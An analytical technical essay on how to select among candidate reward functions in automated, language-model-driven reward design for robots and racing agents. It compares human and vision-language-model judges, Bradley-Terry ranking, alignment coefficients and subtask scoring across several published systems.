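None of these studies compares different questions for judges to answer when every attempt has failed, so the design has to rest on indirect evidence. Yu and colleagues asked for the best and worst performance, which suits a round where some policies work. If judges were asked this about the robot arms from earlier, they would probably prefer the arm that hovers neatly beside the cube to the one that swipes at it. A better question includes what will happen to the winner, for example "Which of these would you keep training for twice as long?" or "Which would you start from if you could change the reward?"

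Asking for the worst attempt as well accounts for 20 of ICPL's 49 comparisons, and it's unclear whether it helps. Using simulated preferences, Yu and colleagues tested two shorter prompts that differed only in whether they included the worst attempt's reward function as a bad example. Scores were higher without it on four tasks, lower on three and the same on two. The bad example could do harm when every attempt has failed. If a viewer marks the swiping arm as worst, the language model is told not to build on its code, which may contain the only component for lifting.

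Fully ranking six videos takes at most 10 comparisons if they are made in an efficient order, while ICPL counts 9 per round for picking only the best and worst. Ranking 16 videos can take 45 or more, while finding the best takes 15. The extra comparisons are worthwhile only if the search uses the lower places, as REvolve does. Asking for the best two would often be a good compromise. In the Humanoid trial, the volunteer correctly narrowed six policies down to the fastest two but then picked the wrong one, so keeping both would have retained the top scorer.

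Viewers also need a "cannot tell" option, separate from a tie. A tie means that two attempts look equally good, and Elo adjusts their ratings accordingly. If a candidate rated 1600 ties with one rated 1500, it loses about 4.5 points and the other gains as many. "Cannot tell" should leave both ratings unchanged. If viewers choose it often, the video is probably missing something that the task depends on, as with Anymal's commands, and physical measurements would be a better basis for choosing.

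Free text is worth collecting even when the choice is uncertain, because a comment like "It reaches the cube but never closes its fingers" is useful to the language model whichever candidate wins. Checkboxes are quicker and easier to add up across viewers, but someone has to write the list in advance, and it may omit unexpected failures. It is safer to ask viewers what they saw than how to fix it. In the kettle task, a viewer could have seen the left hand stop short of its handle, but not that the bonus for going closer could be negative.

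The number of clips matters because one episode can misrepresent a policy. If an arm lifts the cube in one episode out of five, a single clip has a 20% chance of showing a lift, and five clips have a 67% chance of showing at least one. Watching five 35-second clips for each of six candidates takes about 17 minutes, compared with hours of training before each round. All candidates should start from the same positions, so that none wins because its cube was easier to reach. If the winner will get more training, clips from halfway through the run are also useful, because they help show whether the policy was still improving when training ended.

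## Asking a model to compare attempts in pairs

People have to spend time watching clips in every round, and more candidates mean more clips. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text, can watch them instead. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a VLM as the judge in a search that had no measure of task success. (They are a different group from Ma, Liang and colleagues, who built Eureka.) Their agents drive a car in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game, and the task was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". A program can easily read the finishing position, but developers usually rely on expert judges to assess sportsmanship.

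A search has four rounds, and each round goes as follows.

1. A language model writes ten candidate rewards. It sees a commented list of the variables that describe the cars and the track, but not the game's code.
2. A filter keeps the five candidates that agree best with the judge's verdicts from earlier rounds.
3. The learning algorithm trains a policy on each of the five.
4. The VLM compares every pair of policies. Five policies make 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs.
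5. A Bradley-Terry model turns the ten verdicts into a ranking, and the system keeps the top reward.
6. A person watches the winning policy and comments on its driving. The comments go into the next prompt, along with the winner's code and the values of its components during training.

The next round's policies also learn from some of the winner's recorded driving, along with their own. A bad choice therefore affects the next round's training data as well as its reward code.

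Fully training a policy takes about 1,500 epochs, or ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each candidate reward gets only 300 epochs, about two days at that speed. Only the reward that wins the last round is used for full training.

### How the judge compares two drivers

Videos of the four-lap races run from 10 to 30 minutes, but the VLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, sees only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever ends sooner. The system cuts this footage into 15-second clips. For each clip, the VLM receives the frames from both cars, along with numerical trajectory data from the game for every frame, and describes and compares what the cars did. A language model then reads all the descriptions, up to 12 for each pair, and names the better driver.

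Ma, Subramanian and colleagues found it important to show both clips together. A description with mistakes can still be useful if it correctly conveys which car did better.

The final prompt asks which agent is preferable at achieving the goal "or making progress towards" it, so the judge can compare attempts that don't succeed. But the judge can't declare a tie. If two cars sit motionless on the starting grid, it still has to name a winner, and the system records that verdict like any other.

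### From ten verdicts to one winner

The Bradley-Terry model gives each candidate i a positive number π_i, called its strength. As Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets it out, the probability that i beats j is

p_ij = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. The Elo ratings in REvolve use the same formula, with π = 10^(rating/400). Unlike Elo, a Bradley-Terry fit uses all the verdicts at once, so their order doesn't matter.

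Suppose the judge compares policies A to E and its verdicts are as follows:

| Policy | Beats | Wins | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D, E | 3 | 1.93 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 1.93 |
| C | A, D, E | 3 | 1.93 |
| D | E | 1 | 0.51 |
| E | none | 0 | 0.23 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no ranking fits all three verdicts. The other seven verdicts create no inconsistencies.

The simplest fit fails on this table because, as Newman explains, finite strengths exist only if a chain of wins leads from every candidate to every other. D and E never beat any of the top three, so the fitted strengths of the two groups would keep moving further apart. Newman fixes this by adding a mild assumption about the strengths before fitting, which has the same effect as giving every candidate one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent with a strength of 1. This produces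 the strengths in the table, which give A a 1.93 / (1.93 + 0.51) = 79% chance of beating D.

Fitting the model still leaves A, B and C tied for first place, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains why. Reversing all three verdicts in the loop doesn't change any candidate's number of wins, and the fit depends only on those numbers. The programmer's argmax function then picks the winner, as it does in a round of zeros, but only from A, B and C. A loop lower in the ranking would matter less. If A had beaten everyone and the loop had been among B, C and D, A would still have won.

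When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry ranking matches the ranking by number of wins, which *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls a familiar result. The Gran Turismo system compares each pair once, so it could count wins instead. The Bradley-Terry model becomes useful when some pairs get extra comparisons. In the example, the obvious next step is to ask the judge again about A, B and C, with the clips in the opposite order.

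Inconsistent triples can also help show whether a judge is guessing. Five policies contain ten triples, and a judge who flipped a coin would make each one inconsistent with probability 1/4, averaging about 2.5 per round. A judge who produces far fewer over several rounds is responding to something stable, but not necessarily to the quality of the driving. For example, a judge who always preferred whichever clip came first could produce a perfectly consistent ranking that followed the order of the list. The system couldn't detect this because it collects only one verdict per pair.

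### How often the judge agreed with people

To check the judge, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues randomly chose ten rounds from their full system, which gave them 100 pairs of policies. Ten people who knew the game each labelled 20 to 30 pairs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and every pair got labels from at least two people. The agreement rates were:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| People with each other | 78.54% |
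| VLM with video and trajectory data | 74.14% |
| VLM with trajectory data only | 71.48% |
| VLM with video only | 62.96% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the judge that sees both video and trajectory data comes close to people. But most of its agreement seems to come from the trajectory data. Adding video to the trajectory data raised agreement by less than three points, which is about seven labels out of 250 and could easily be chance. Removing the trajectory data lowered it by 11 points. People saw only the videos and still agreed more often than the VLM did, so the videos contained enough information for higher agreement. Newer models may be better at extracting that information, but a judge that sees only video should be tested separately.

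Ma, Subramanian and colleagues suggest treating the 78.54% as an upper bound for the judge, but a judge could exceed it. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person independently finds it 88% of the time. Two people would then agree on about 79% of pairs, but a judge who was always right would agree with each of them on 88%. On the same assumptions, an agreement rate of 74% would mean the judge is right about 82% of the time. However, some pairs may have no right answer, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a fast, rough drive is better than a slow, clean one.

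These rates apply to single pairs, and a judge who is right on most pairs can still pick the wrong overall winner.

### What the judge and the written comments contributed

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues compared three versions of the system and ran ten searches with each. They fully trained agents on the final reward from each search, then raced them from last place against 19 cars controlled by the game. An agent counted as valid if its time in contact with other cars and its time off the course stayed within limits. To set these limits, they raced five copies of GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent whose reward experts had refined by hand, and took the highest time on each measure.

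| Version | Rewards written and trained per round | Comments from | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 written, 5 trained | a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate | 1 written, 1 trained | a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model's comments | 10 written, 5 trained | a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The one-candidate version has no filter and no judge. It closely approximates the full system with a useless judge, because picking one of five trained policies at random is much like training only one. The difference between the two versions therefore estimates how much selection contributed. The full system produced 10 valid agents in ten searches, and the one-candidate version produced 8. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear in nearly half of such experiments. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues conclude that searching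 over several rewards clearly made the results both better and more consistent. The counts favor the full system, but ten searches per version are too few to establish that conclusion.

The drop from 10 to 3 is much too large to be chance, but it isn't evidence against the judge, because both versions used the same VLM to select winners in the same way. They differed in step 6, where a language model's summary of the winner's driving replaced the person's comments. So the experiment measures how much the written feedback affects the model's revisions of the reward. Most of the agents produced with the summaries spent too much time off the course or in contact with other cars.

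This version also changed the kind of feedback, as well as who wrote it. The prompt for the summary told the model to stay objective, not to call any behaviour good or bad, and not to mention the other agent. A person might write that the car cuts corners and must stop doing so, whereas a neutral summary would only report that the car left the track several times. The model revising the reward would then have to judge whether that was a problem. A model allowed to criticise might have done better, but none of the versions tested this.

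The full system also ran on two tasks that had no available success measure, racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. The people who watched the results judged that one search was enough for each task.

### Scoring a reward before training it

The filter in step 2 is meant to discard weak reward functions before the system spends time training with them. The system runs each new reward function on existing rollouts and checks whether it gives higher scores to the ones the judge preferred.

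The filter uses a trajectory alignment coefficient. D is the set of stored pairs, each with the judge's verdict. For each rollout in a pair, the computer works out the average reward per step under the new reward function R. If the rollout that the judge preferred has the higher average, R agrees with the judge on that pair. With P as the number of agreements and |D| as the number of pairs,

σ(R, D) = (2P − |D|) / |D|

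The coefficient is 1 if the reward agrees with every verdict, 0 if it agrees with half, and −1 if it agrees with none. If a reward agrees with eight out of ten verdicts, its coefficient is (16 − 10) / 10 = 0.6.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the coefficient to help people check whether a reward matches an expert's preferences. Their version also allows for ties:

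σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here Q is the number of disagreements, X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y is the number that tie only for the expert. Without ties, the expression simplifies to (P − Q) / (P + Q), which is the racing formula.

In one example, a self-driving car's reward is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher. The safe trip, the parked car, the risky car and the crash make six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches theirs on the other five. The coefficient is the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total, which gives (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

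Only the order of the rollouts matters, so multiplying a reward by ten doesn't change its coefficient. The comparison also uses the same rollouts for every candidate. This avoids two problems with comparing training records, where the scales differ and each candidate is graded on its own components.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience in reinforcement learning. Participants repeatedly chose between two reward functions for an agent that has to eat and drink in a small grid world. With only the reward functions and an expert's ranking of 12 rollouts, they chose the reward that trained the better policy 65% of the time. When they could also see each reward's coefficient, this rose to 93%, and adding a chart of the two rankings brought it to 95%. The expert's ranking actually came from the task's own success measure, so the test shows that the coefficient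 is useful when the preferences are accurate, but a VLM's verdicts would be less reliable.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) used a person's preferences and a harder task. They asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Six saw the coefficient after each change, and the resulting policies landed on the pad 63% of the time. The other five saw only the total reward for each rollout, and their policies did so 20% of the time. The groups were small and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

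The same team then used a computer to find the weights that best agreed with the expert on all 148 labelled pairs. It maximised a smooth version of the coefficient, because the coefficient itself changes in jumps as the weights vary. Policies trained on these weights landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 100% for policies trained on the game's default reward. The default reward uses the same eight features, so better weights existed, but 148 labelled pairs weren't enough to find them reliably.

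### How many verdicts the filter needs

The Gran Turismo searches had far fewer verdicts. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues pooled the 400 verdicts from all ten searches that used the full system and drew random subsets of different sizes. They calculated every trained reward's coefficient from each subset, then checked how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the policy that the judge preferred. The coefficient did comfortably better than guessing only when the subset had about 100 verdicts.

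A single search collects 10 verdicts per round, for a total of at most 40. The last 10 arrive after the filter's final run, so the filter never has more than 30. In the first round it has none, so the choice of which five rewards to train is arbitrary. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the filter probably didn't help much.

Even 100 may be an underestimate, because the verdicts used to calculate the coefficients were also among those to be predicted. Suppose policy A beat policy B in a stored verdict. A's reward probably ranks A higher too, because A learned to score well on it, and B's reward probably ranks B higher for the same reason. The verdict therefore raises A's coefficient and lowers B's, which helps the coefficients predict that same verdict. Verdicts from ten separate searches are also likely to cover more varied driving than the same number from one search.

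The system could collect more comparisons without further training if it compared all the policies trained so far, instead of only those from the same round. The 15 policies trained before the fourth round make 105 pairs, although these pairs share 15 rollouts and so contain less information than 105 pairs of unrelated rollouts. Comparing across rounds would also show whether the search was improving, as in REvolve.

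### If none of the cars could drive

The judged policies had only a fifth of the full training, so they probably hadn't finished learning, but they could drive. The judge was choosing between better and worse racing, so the 74% agreement rate applies only to that kind of choice. Nobody measured the rate for cars that all hit the first wall. Agreement could be lower there because there is less to see, and people might also agree less with each other.

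Trajectory data would probably still help if it included something that varied between the failures. Distance travelled would help a judge compare cars that crash at different corners, but not cars that never leave the grid, because it would be zero for all of them. The choice of footage also matters. The first three minutes are a reasonable sample of a race, but success in many tasks depends on a late step. If the arm has to lift a cube and hold it, a judge who sees only the start of each attempt may never see the lift.

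A more basic problem with the filter is that after a round of total failure, the stored pairs contain only failures. Muslimani and colleagues recommend comparing rollouts that behave very differently, and their own set of 12 ranged from very poor to nearly optimal. With only failures, a reward for the arm could agree with the judge on every pair and still have a mistake in the component for holding the cube, because no stored rollout gets that far. The filter also can't assess a sparse reward, which gives every failed rollout a score of zero. A few successful rollouts from another source, such as a person controlling the arm, would help with both problems. Muslimani and colleagues mention human demonstrations as one option.

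The judge's mistakes could also affect later rounds, because each verdict goes into the stored set and helps decide which rewards get trained next. If the judge guesses on ten pairs of motionless cars, for example, the filter in the next round would select the five rewards that best match those guesses, with no record of how confident the judge was. Letting the judge answer "cannot tell" would keep such pairs out of the set.

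Finally, choosing well may make little difference if the candidates are nearly the same. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues examined all 200 rewards from the full system and found that every one included some reward for progress and penalties for collisions and leaving the track. When they adjusted the weights on each reward's components to match one of their best rewards, nearly all of the rewards became almost perfectly correlated with it, so the candidates differed mainly in their weights. That is enough variety if one of the weightings produces a car that drives. If every car fails because all the rewards lack the same component, choosing between them can't fix that, but a person's written comment might prompt the language model to add the missing component.

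## Scoring failed attempts against a list of subtasks

Comparing two failed attempts shows which is better, but not how far either got. A judge can record that by dividing the task into steps and scoring each attempt on every step. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, a system that does this with a vision-language model as the judge.

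RDA starts from a written instruction and the code of the simulated environment. The VLM, OpenAI's GPT-5, splits the instruction into about five subtasks, or about ten if the task is long. The last subtask is to meet the task's success condition. The search then runs for five rounds.

1. GPT-5 writes several candidate rewards with components that correspond to the subtasks. A round has four candidates for tasks with a robot arm and eight for tasks with a humanoid.
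2. The learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate. To save time, it can start from the best policy of the previous round.
3. The computer records three rollouts of each policy.
4. For each rollout, GPT-5 receives up to 20 images, the reward code and the logged values of the reward's components. It gives every subtask 1 for success, 0.5 for partial success or 0 for failure, and explains each mark.
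5. The system averages the marks and keeps the candidate with the highest average.
6. GPT-5 reads a summary of the winner's failures, rewords at most one subtask, and revises the winner's code to produce the next candidates.

If s_kj is the mark for subtask j in rollout k, a candidate's score over K rollouts and J subtasks is

s̄ = (1 / KJ) × Σ_k Σ_j s_kj

RDA's revision instructions are better suited than Eureka's to a round in which every policy scores zero. Eureka's call for rewriting the whole reward whenever success stays near zero, while RDA's suggest this only if every subtask fails. The next round can therefore build on the reward code from a failed policy that completed some subtasks.

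The judge also has indirect access to F. RDA prompts GPT-5 to include a large success bonus in every reward function, and the judge sees the logged value of that bonus, so it can recognise a successful rollout without relying on the images. In an all-zero round, the bonus is zero for every candidate, and the choice between them depends on the marks for the other subtasks.

### From a leaning torso to a two-hand gate

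In one task, a simulated humanoid has to walk to a box, stand behind it and push it to a target with both hands. RDA split this into seven subtasks. In the rollout Lee and colleagues show, the robot crouches, leans its upper body against the box and shoves it towards the target. GPT-5 gave full marks for getting behind the box and for lining it up with the target, and half marks for the other five subtasks. The average was 4.5 / 7, or about 0.64.

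This rollout failed. The box stopped near the target, but the success bonus stayed at zero for the whole episode. The judge still gave half marks for the last subtask, which was to stop the box within 0.1 metres of the target.

The most useful mark was the one for placing both hands on the box. The hand-contact component read 0.14 at one point and 0.25 shortly afterwards, and the images showed the robot leaning. GPT-5 concluded that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for using the hands. It reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the box and continuous contact. Then it changed the code so that each hand has a contact score between 0 and 1, and the lower score multiplies the reward for moving the box:

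forward reward = forward motion × min(left contact, right contact)

A multiplier of this kind is called a gate. If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right hand scores 0, the robot earns nothing for forward motion. Multiplying by the average of the two scores would let it keep 40% of that reward.

The images made this diagnosis easier because the low contact values in a training record could have come from one hand on the box, two hands hovering near it, or a robot that only brushed against it.

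The gate is a good fix for a robot that already pushes the box, but it could be a bad one for a robot that has never moved it. That robot would no longer get any reward for pushing with its chest, which may be the easiest way to start. A judge therefore has to consider the policy's progress as well as what looks wrong in the video.

### A task on which Eureka scored zero

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, using the same language model, instructions and amount of training for both. They report the success rate, F, and an alignment rate, which measures how well the behaviour follows the instruction. For the alignment rate, GPT-4.1 rates five videos of each policy four times each on a five-point scale, and the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

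On 12 robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark, RDA scored 0.90 for success and 0.95 for alignment, and Eureka scored 0.87 for both. On four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench, RDA scored higher than Eureka for alignment (0.70 against 0.47) but lower for success (0.42 against 0.52). HumanoidBench's own hand-written rewards scored 0.16 for alignment and 0.05 for success on these tasks.

The results for single tasks are more informative about total failure. The first row below covers a ManiSkill task, and the others cover the four humanoid tasks.

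| Task | Success, RDA | Success, Eureka | Alignment, RDA | Alignment, Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlugCharger | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Push | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Package | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Door | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Basketball | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In PlugCharger, the arm has to pick up a charger and insert it into a socket, with an error of at most 5 millimetres and about 11 degrees. Eureka and the hand-written reward both scored zero. Eureka keeps its highest-scoring candidate, so a final score of zero suggests that none of the 20 candidates in a search worked reliably. Of the experiments described so far, this is the closest to a search in which every candidate fails. RDA reached 67%, probably by succeeding with two of the three random seeds.

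PlugCharger also accounts for RDA's whole lead in success on ManiSkill. On the other 11 tasks, Eureka averaged 0.95 and RDA 0.92.

Two of the humanoid tasks are less encouraging. In Door, neither system ever succeeded, even though RDA's judge could rank the failures by their marks. In Basketball, Eureka sometimes scored and RDA never did. Lee and colleagues found that the reward for catching the ball kept the robot from trying to throw it. RDA may also have rejected a candidate that sometimes scored, because it chooses by the judge's average mark and not by F. Of the three tasks where at least one system ended with no successes, RDA did better than Eureka on one, worse on another and equally badly on the third.

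### Choosing a candidate or diagnosing it

PlugCharger shows that RDA can succeed where Eureka fails, but not that its judge is good at choosing between failures. Lee and colleagues therefore added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results over PlugCharger and Package:

| Version | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| With training that continues from the previous best policy | 0.55 | 0.35 |
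| With visual analysis of rollouts as well | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Visual analysis made the largest difference, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of its written diagnosis of each failure from the effect of using it to choose between reward functions. The Gran Turismo searches suggest that the diagnosis matters more, because their results worsened far more with weaker written feedback than without a choice between reward functions.

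Another experiment, on the same two tasks, varied the number of candidates per round. Success was 0.20 with one candidate, 0.51 with two, 0.90 with four and 1.00 with eight. The diagnosis alone achieved little, since with one candidate there is nothing to choose between. A judge that chose at random would gain little from extra candidates, so RDA's choices must contain some information. However, the judge can see the success bonus, so it may only have recognised a success once one appeared, and the results would look much the same if it had no skill at ranking failures.

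The evidence that subtasks improve success is weak. It consists of the last step in the table, from 0.83 to 1.00, which Lee and colleagues attribute to better performance on PlugCharger. But their single-task results for full RDA are 0.67 on PlugCharger and 1.00 on Package, which average to about 0.83, the same as the version without subtasks. The number of candidates may explain part of the conflict, because the main PlugCharger result used four per round and the table's 1.00 matches the result for eight. With three seeds per task, one extra failure would lower the average by about 0.17, so the whole gap could come from a single run.

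### What an average favours

In a printed rollout from PlugCharger, a failed attempt scored 0.70. The arm approaches the charger, grasps it, lifts it, carries it to the socket and holds it there until the episode ends. GPT-5 marked the five subtasks 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. It also gave a good explanation of the failure, which was that the reward levelled off near the socket, so pushing further added little reward. But the average score decides which candidate survives, and a policy can get 0.60 just by lifting the charger.

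The same thing can happen with the arm that has to lift a cube and hold it. Suppose there are four subtasks and two failed policies:

| Subtask | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cube | 1 | 0.5 |
| Grip it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lift it to the mark | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hold it for two seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.375 |

Policy A grips the cube neatly but never lifts it. Policy B is clumsy but sometimes gets the cube partway up. Policy A scores higher because two of the four subtasks come before the lift. If GPT-5 had split "reach the cube" into moving above it and lowering the gripper, A's lead would have grown without any change in either policy.

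Choosing by average score can even mean rejecting a policy that sometimes completes the task. Suppose policy C completes the whole task in one of three rollouts and fails every subtask in the other two. Its score is 4/12, or 0.33, which is lower than A's. This is easy to prevent by choosing on F whenever any candidate succeeds and using the judge only when they all fail.

Some systems make a policy pass each subtask before it gets credit for the next. *SAIL* (2026) searches for a good robot trajectory in simulation, using a VLM to estimate how complete the current subtask is and moving on only when the estimate reaches 100%. If the rollout ends first, the trajectory counts as failing at that subtask. This prevents credit for a late step that the robot reached by skipping an earlier one. But it wouldn't help policy B, which would stop at the first subtask. The humanoid that leaned on the box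 would also score badly, because it got only half marks for standing upright and so would get no credit for pushing the box most of the way.

A rule that rewards the furthest subtask with any credit would choose B, but one mistaken half mark on a late subtask could decide the round. The average is less sensitive to a single mistake, and it can distinguish between policies that never get near the last step. I'd keep the average for early rounds, when the failures differ mainly in the first few subtasks, and look separately at the last subtasks once several candidates can complete the easy ones.

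*CRAFT* (2025), a system for teaching several robots to work together, avoids choosing between failures by training on one subtask at a time. The next subtask begins only after a VLM judges that the policy has passed the current one. In one example, the robots failed to raise a pot by the required 0.05 metres. A VLM found that the reward's lifting component was too weak compared with the one for keeping the pot balanced, and the policy trained on the revised reward reached the height. But if one subtask proves too hard, the search has no other candidate to fall back on.

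RDA's average is also unreliable for comparing candidates from different rounds, because the subtasks may have changed between them. At the end of a search, RDA returns the best-scoring reward from any round. "Place both hands on the box" is easier to satisfy than "plant both palms flat and keep them there", so an early policy could keep a higher score than a later one that behaves better. Scoring the finalists again on the same list would fix this without further training.

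### Marks based on the reward's own numbers

Under RDA's prompt, the judge has to describe the behaviour from the images and then classify success using the reward values. These values come from the candidate reward function that the judge is marking, so this is another form of the earlier problem of grading each candidate by its own standard.

The revised reward for the box shows how this could mislead a judge. Its contact score for each hand is roughly e^(−5d), where d is the hand's distance in metres from the centre of the box's rear face. If a robot has both palms flat on the box, 40 centimetres apart, d is 0.2 for each hand and each scores about 0.36. If another candidate reward used e^(−d), the same hands would score about 0.80. In the earlier rollout, GPT-5 gave half marks for hand contact partly because the values "never approach 1.0". By that reasoning, it could give half marks under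 the first reward and full marks under the second, even if the videos were identical.

The judge sees the code, so it could work out what 0.36 means, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to do so. Common physical measurements, such as each hand's distance from the box, would help, as they do with training records. *CRAFT* gives its VLM measurements from the simulation to make its verdicts more reliable.

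### Success as a proxy for the instruction

Lee and colleagues have good reason not to choose by F alone, because F can also be a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the intended one and can rise even when the intended one doesn't. Their definition of the reward design problem replaces F with a score S(π, I), which measures how well a policy π follows an instruction I.

A policy can succeed at the box task without following the instruction. The robot is instructed to stay in contact with the box and push it smoothly, but the success code checks only whether the box is within 0.1 metres of the target horizontally. The code ignores height and ends the episode at the first success, so throwing or kicking the box to the target counts, even if the box is only flying over it. Eureka's policies succeeded 95% of the time on this task, but their alignment was only 0.29 because they threw the box.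 The project page, *RDA* (2026), calls RDA the only method to solve package delivery, which is true only if solving it includes following the instruction.

RDA's search on this task also reached full success early, when its alignment was still 0.30, and alignment rose to 0.68 over the remaining rounds. F could not have guided that improvement, because it gives every candidate that always succeeds the same score of one, just as it gives every failure zero. This is good evidence that a judge can help after success, but it doesn't show that the same judge can rank failures.

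The argument applies to some failures. A humanoid that pushes the box steadily with both hands but stops 12 centimetres from the target scores zero, while one that kicks it onto the target scores one. If the designer cares how the box moves, the first humanoid's policy is probably the better starting point. But in PlugCharger the instruction is to insert the charger, and a policy that holds it neatly in front of the socket hasn't followed that instruction in any useful sense.

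The alignment rates are weaker evidence than the success rates because a VLM produces them. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings so that GPT-5 wouldn't grade its own work, but both models compare images with an instruction and may make the same mistakes. RDA selects candidates using a very similar judgment and Eureka selects them using F, so it isn't surprising that each did better in the humanoid tasks on the measure that matches its selection method. GPT-4.1 was also the judge in the Gran Turismo study, where it was least reliable when given only video.

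One reason for doubt is Basketball, where RDA's policies got a perfect alignment rate of 1.00 but, according to the success code, never scored a basket. Top marks are only for videos in which the robot achieves every goal, so either GPT-4.1 or the success code was wrong. GPT-4.1 seems more likely to be wrong, because the robot had trouble learning to throw. Without Basketball, RDA's lead in alignment on the humanoid tasks shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14. Training directly on such judgments can cause worse problems. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a VLM's yes-or-no verdicts on a nut-assembly task never succeeded, even though its predicted reward rose.

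### Metrics written once for every candidate

A language model can also write a program to score the attempts. LEARN-Opt, the system in which Cardenoso found that the average candidate fails, does this. It needs only a written description of the system and the objective, not F or the environment's source code.

In LEARN-Opt, a language model first works out what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric. It then writes code that calculates the metric from the recorded states and actions, and more code that ranks the candidates. LEARN-Opt repeats this to get three independent rankings and picks the candidate that comes first most often. The same code scores every candidate in every round, so a candidate can't gain from an easily satisfied component or from a change in the list of subtasks.

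Cardenoso ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, with five rounds of eight candidates. Eureka had a hand-written F. A third version used LEARN-Opt's method of writing rewards but chose between them with the hand-written F. The table gives the average result and standard deviation for four of the tasks, tested with the same random seed as the search:

| Task and measure | Eureka | LEARN-Opt | LEARN-Opt with F |
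|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.45 ± 0.21 | 0.64 ± 0.54 | 0.35 ± 0.07 |
| Ant, speed | 5.28 ± 2.23 | 6.27 ± 2.40 | 8.12 ± 0.42 |
| Humanoid, speed | 4.14 ± 1.26 | 4.93 ± 0.67 | 5.33 ± 0.32 |
| Cabinet, share of time with the drawer open | 0.01 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.36 | 0.38 ± 0.37 |

LEARN-Opt beat Eureka on average in three of these tasks, but the comparison with the third version is a better test of its metrics. Choosing by F gave better results on the quadcopter and the ant, and the results varied much less. The language model's metrics were usable, but choosing by them sometimes led to a poor candidate.

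The cabinet task is the closest case to total failure, since Eureka's policies almost never opened the drawer. LEARN-Opt did far better, but adding F barely changed its result, so its lead over Eureka can't be due to its metrics. Cardenoso attributes Eureka's failure to a mismatch between the objective and the source code it received, so a clear description of the task may have helped more than any method of choosing between reward functions.

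Because the results vary so much, Cardenoso recommends running the search several times and keeping the best reward. LEARN-Opt's best runs matched or beat Eureka on most tasks. But Cardenoso picked the best of the ten runs using the hand-written measures, and a designer without such a measure would again have to trust the metrics from the search.

In a separate test on 150 sets of candidates, LEARN-Opt's choice matched that of the hand-written measure less often when each ranking combined more metrics. Long lists of subtasks may have the same problem, although the tasks in the test had simple objectives, such as running fast, for which one metric is enough.

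A metric written by a language model can also reproduce the original tie. If it measures the share of time the drawer is open, every policy that fails to open the drawer scores zero. Measuring the greatest distance the drawer moved would separate a policy that pulls it halfway from one that never moves it. If no policy moves the drawer at all, the metric has to include an earlier step, such as bringing the gripper closer to the handle, and someone again has to decide how much that should count.

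## Failed attempts that look close to success

When every attempt has failed, a judge will often decide which came closest to success by looking at where each one ended up. A small version of the key-and-door task shows how this can go wrong. An agent moves along a corridor of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9. The key is on square 0, the agent starts on square 3, a locked door blocks square 6, and the goal is square 9. Consider two policies that both score zero. One walks to square 5, next to the door, and waits there until time runs out. The other walks away from the door, picks up the key, and runs out of time on square 0.

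| | Squares from the goal | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 14 |
| Waiting at the door | 4 | 16 |
| Holding the key | 9 | 10 |

The agent at the door still has to walk back to the key, pick it up, return, unlock the door and walk to the goal, which takes 5 + 1 + 5 + 1 + 4 = 16 actions, two more than it needed at the start. The agent with the key needs only 5 + 1 + 4 = 10. A judge that uses distance ranks the two agents in the wrong order. A judge that compares the last frame of each video with a picture of success would probably do the same, because an agent beside the door looks much like one that is about to finish.

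The better choice depends on the number of remaining actions and, as with the two robot arms and the cube, on whether the winner will get more training or a revised reward. A judge that measures distance takes neither into account.

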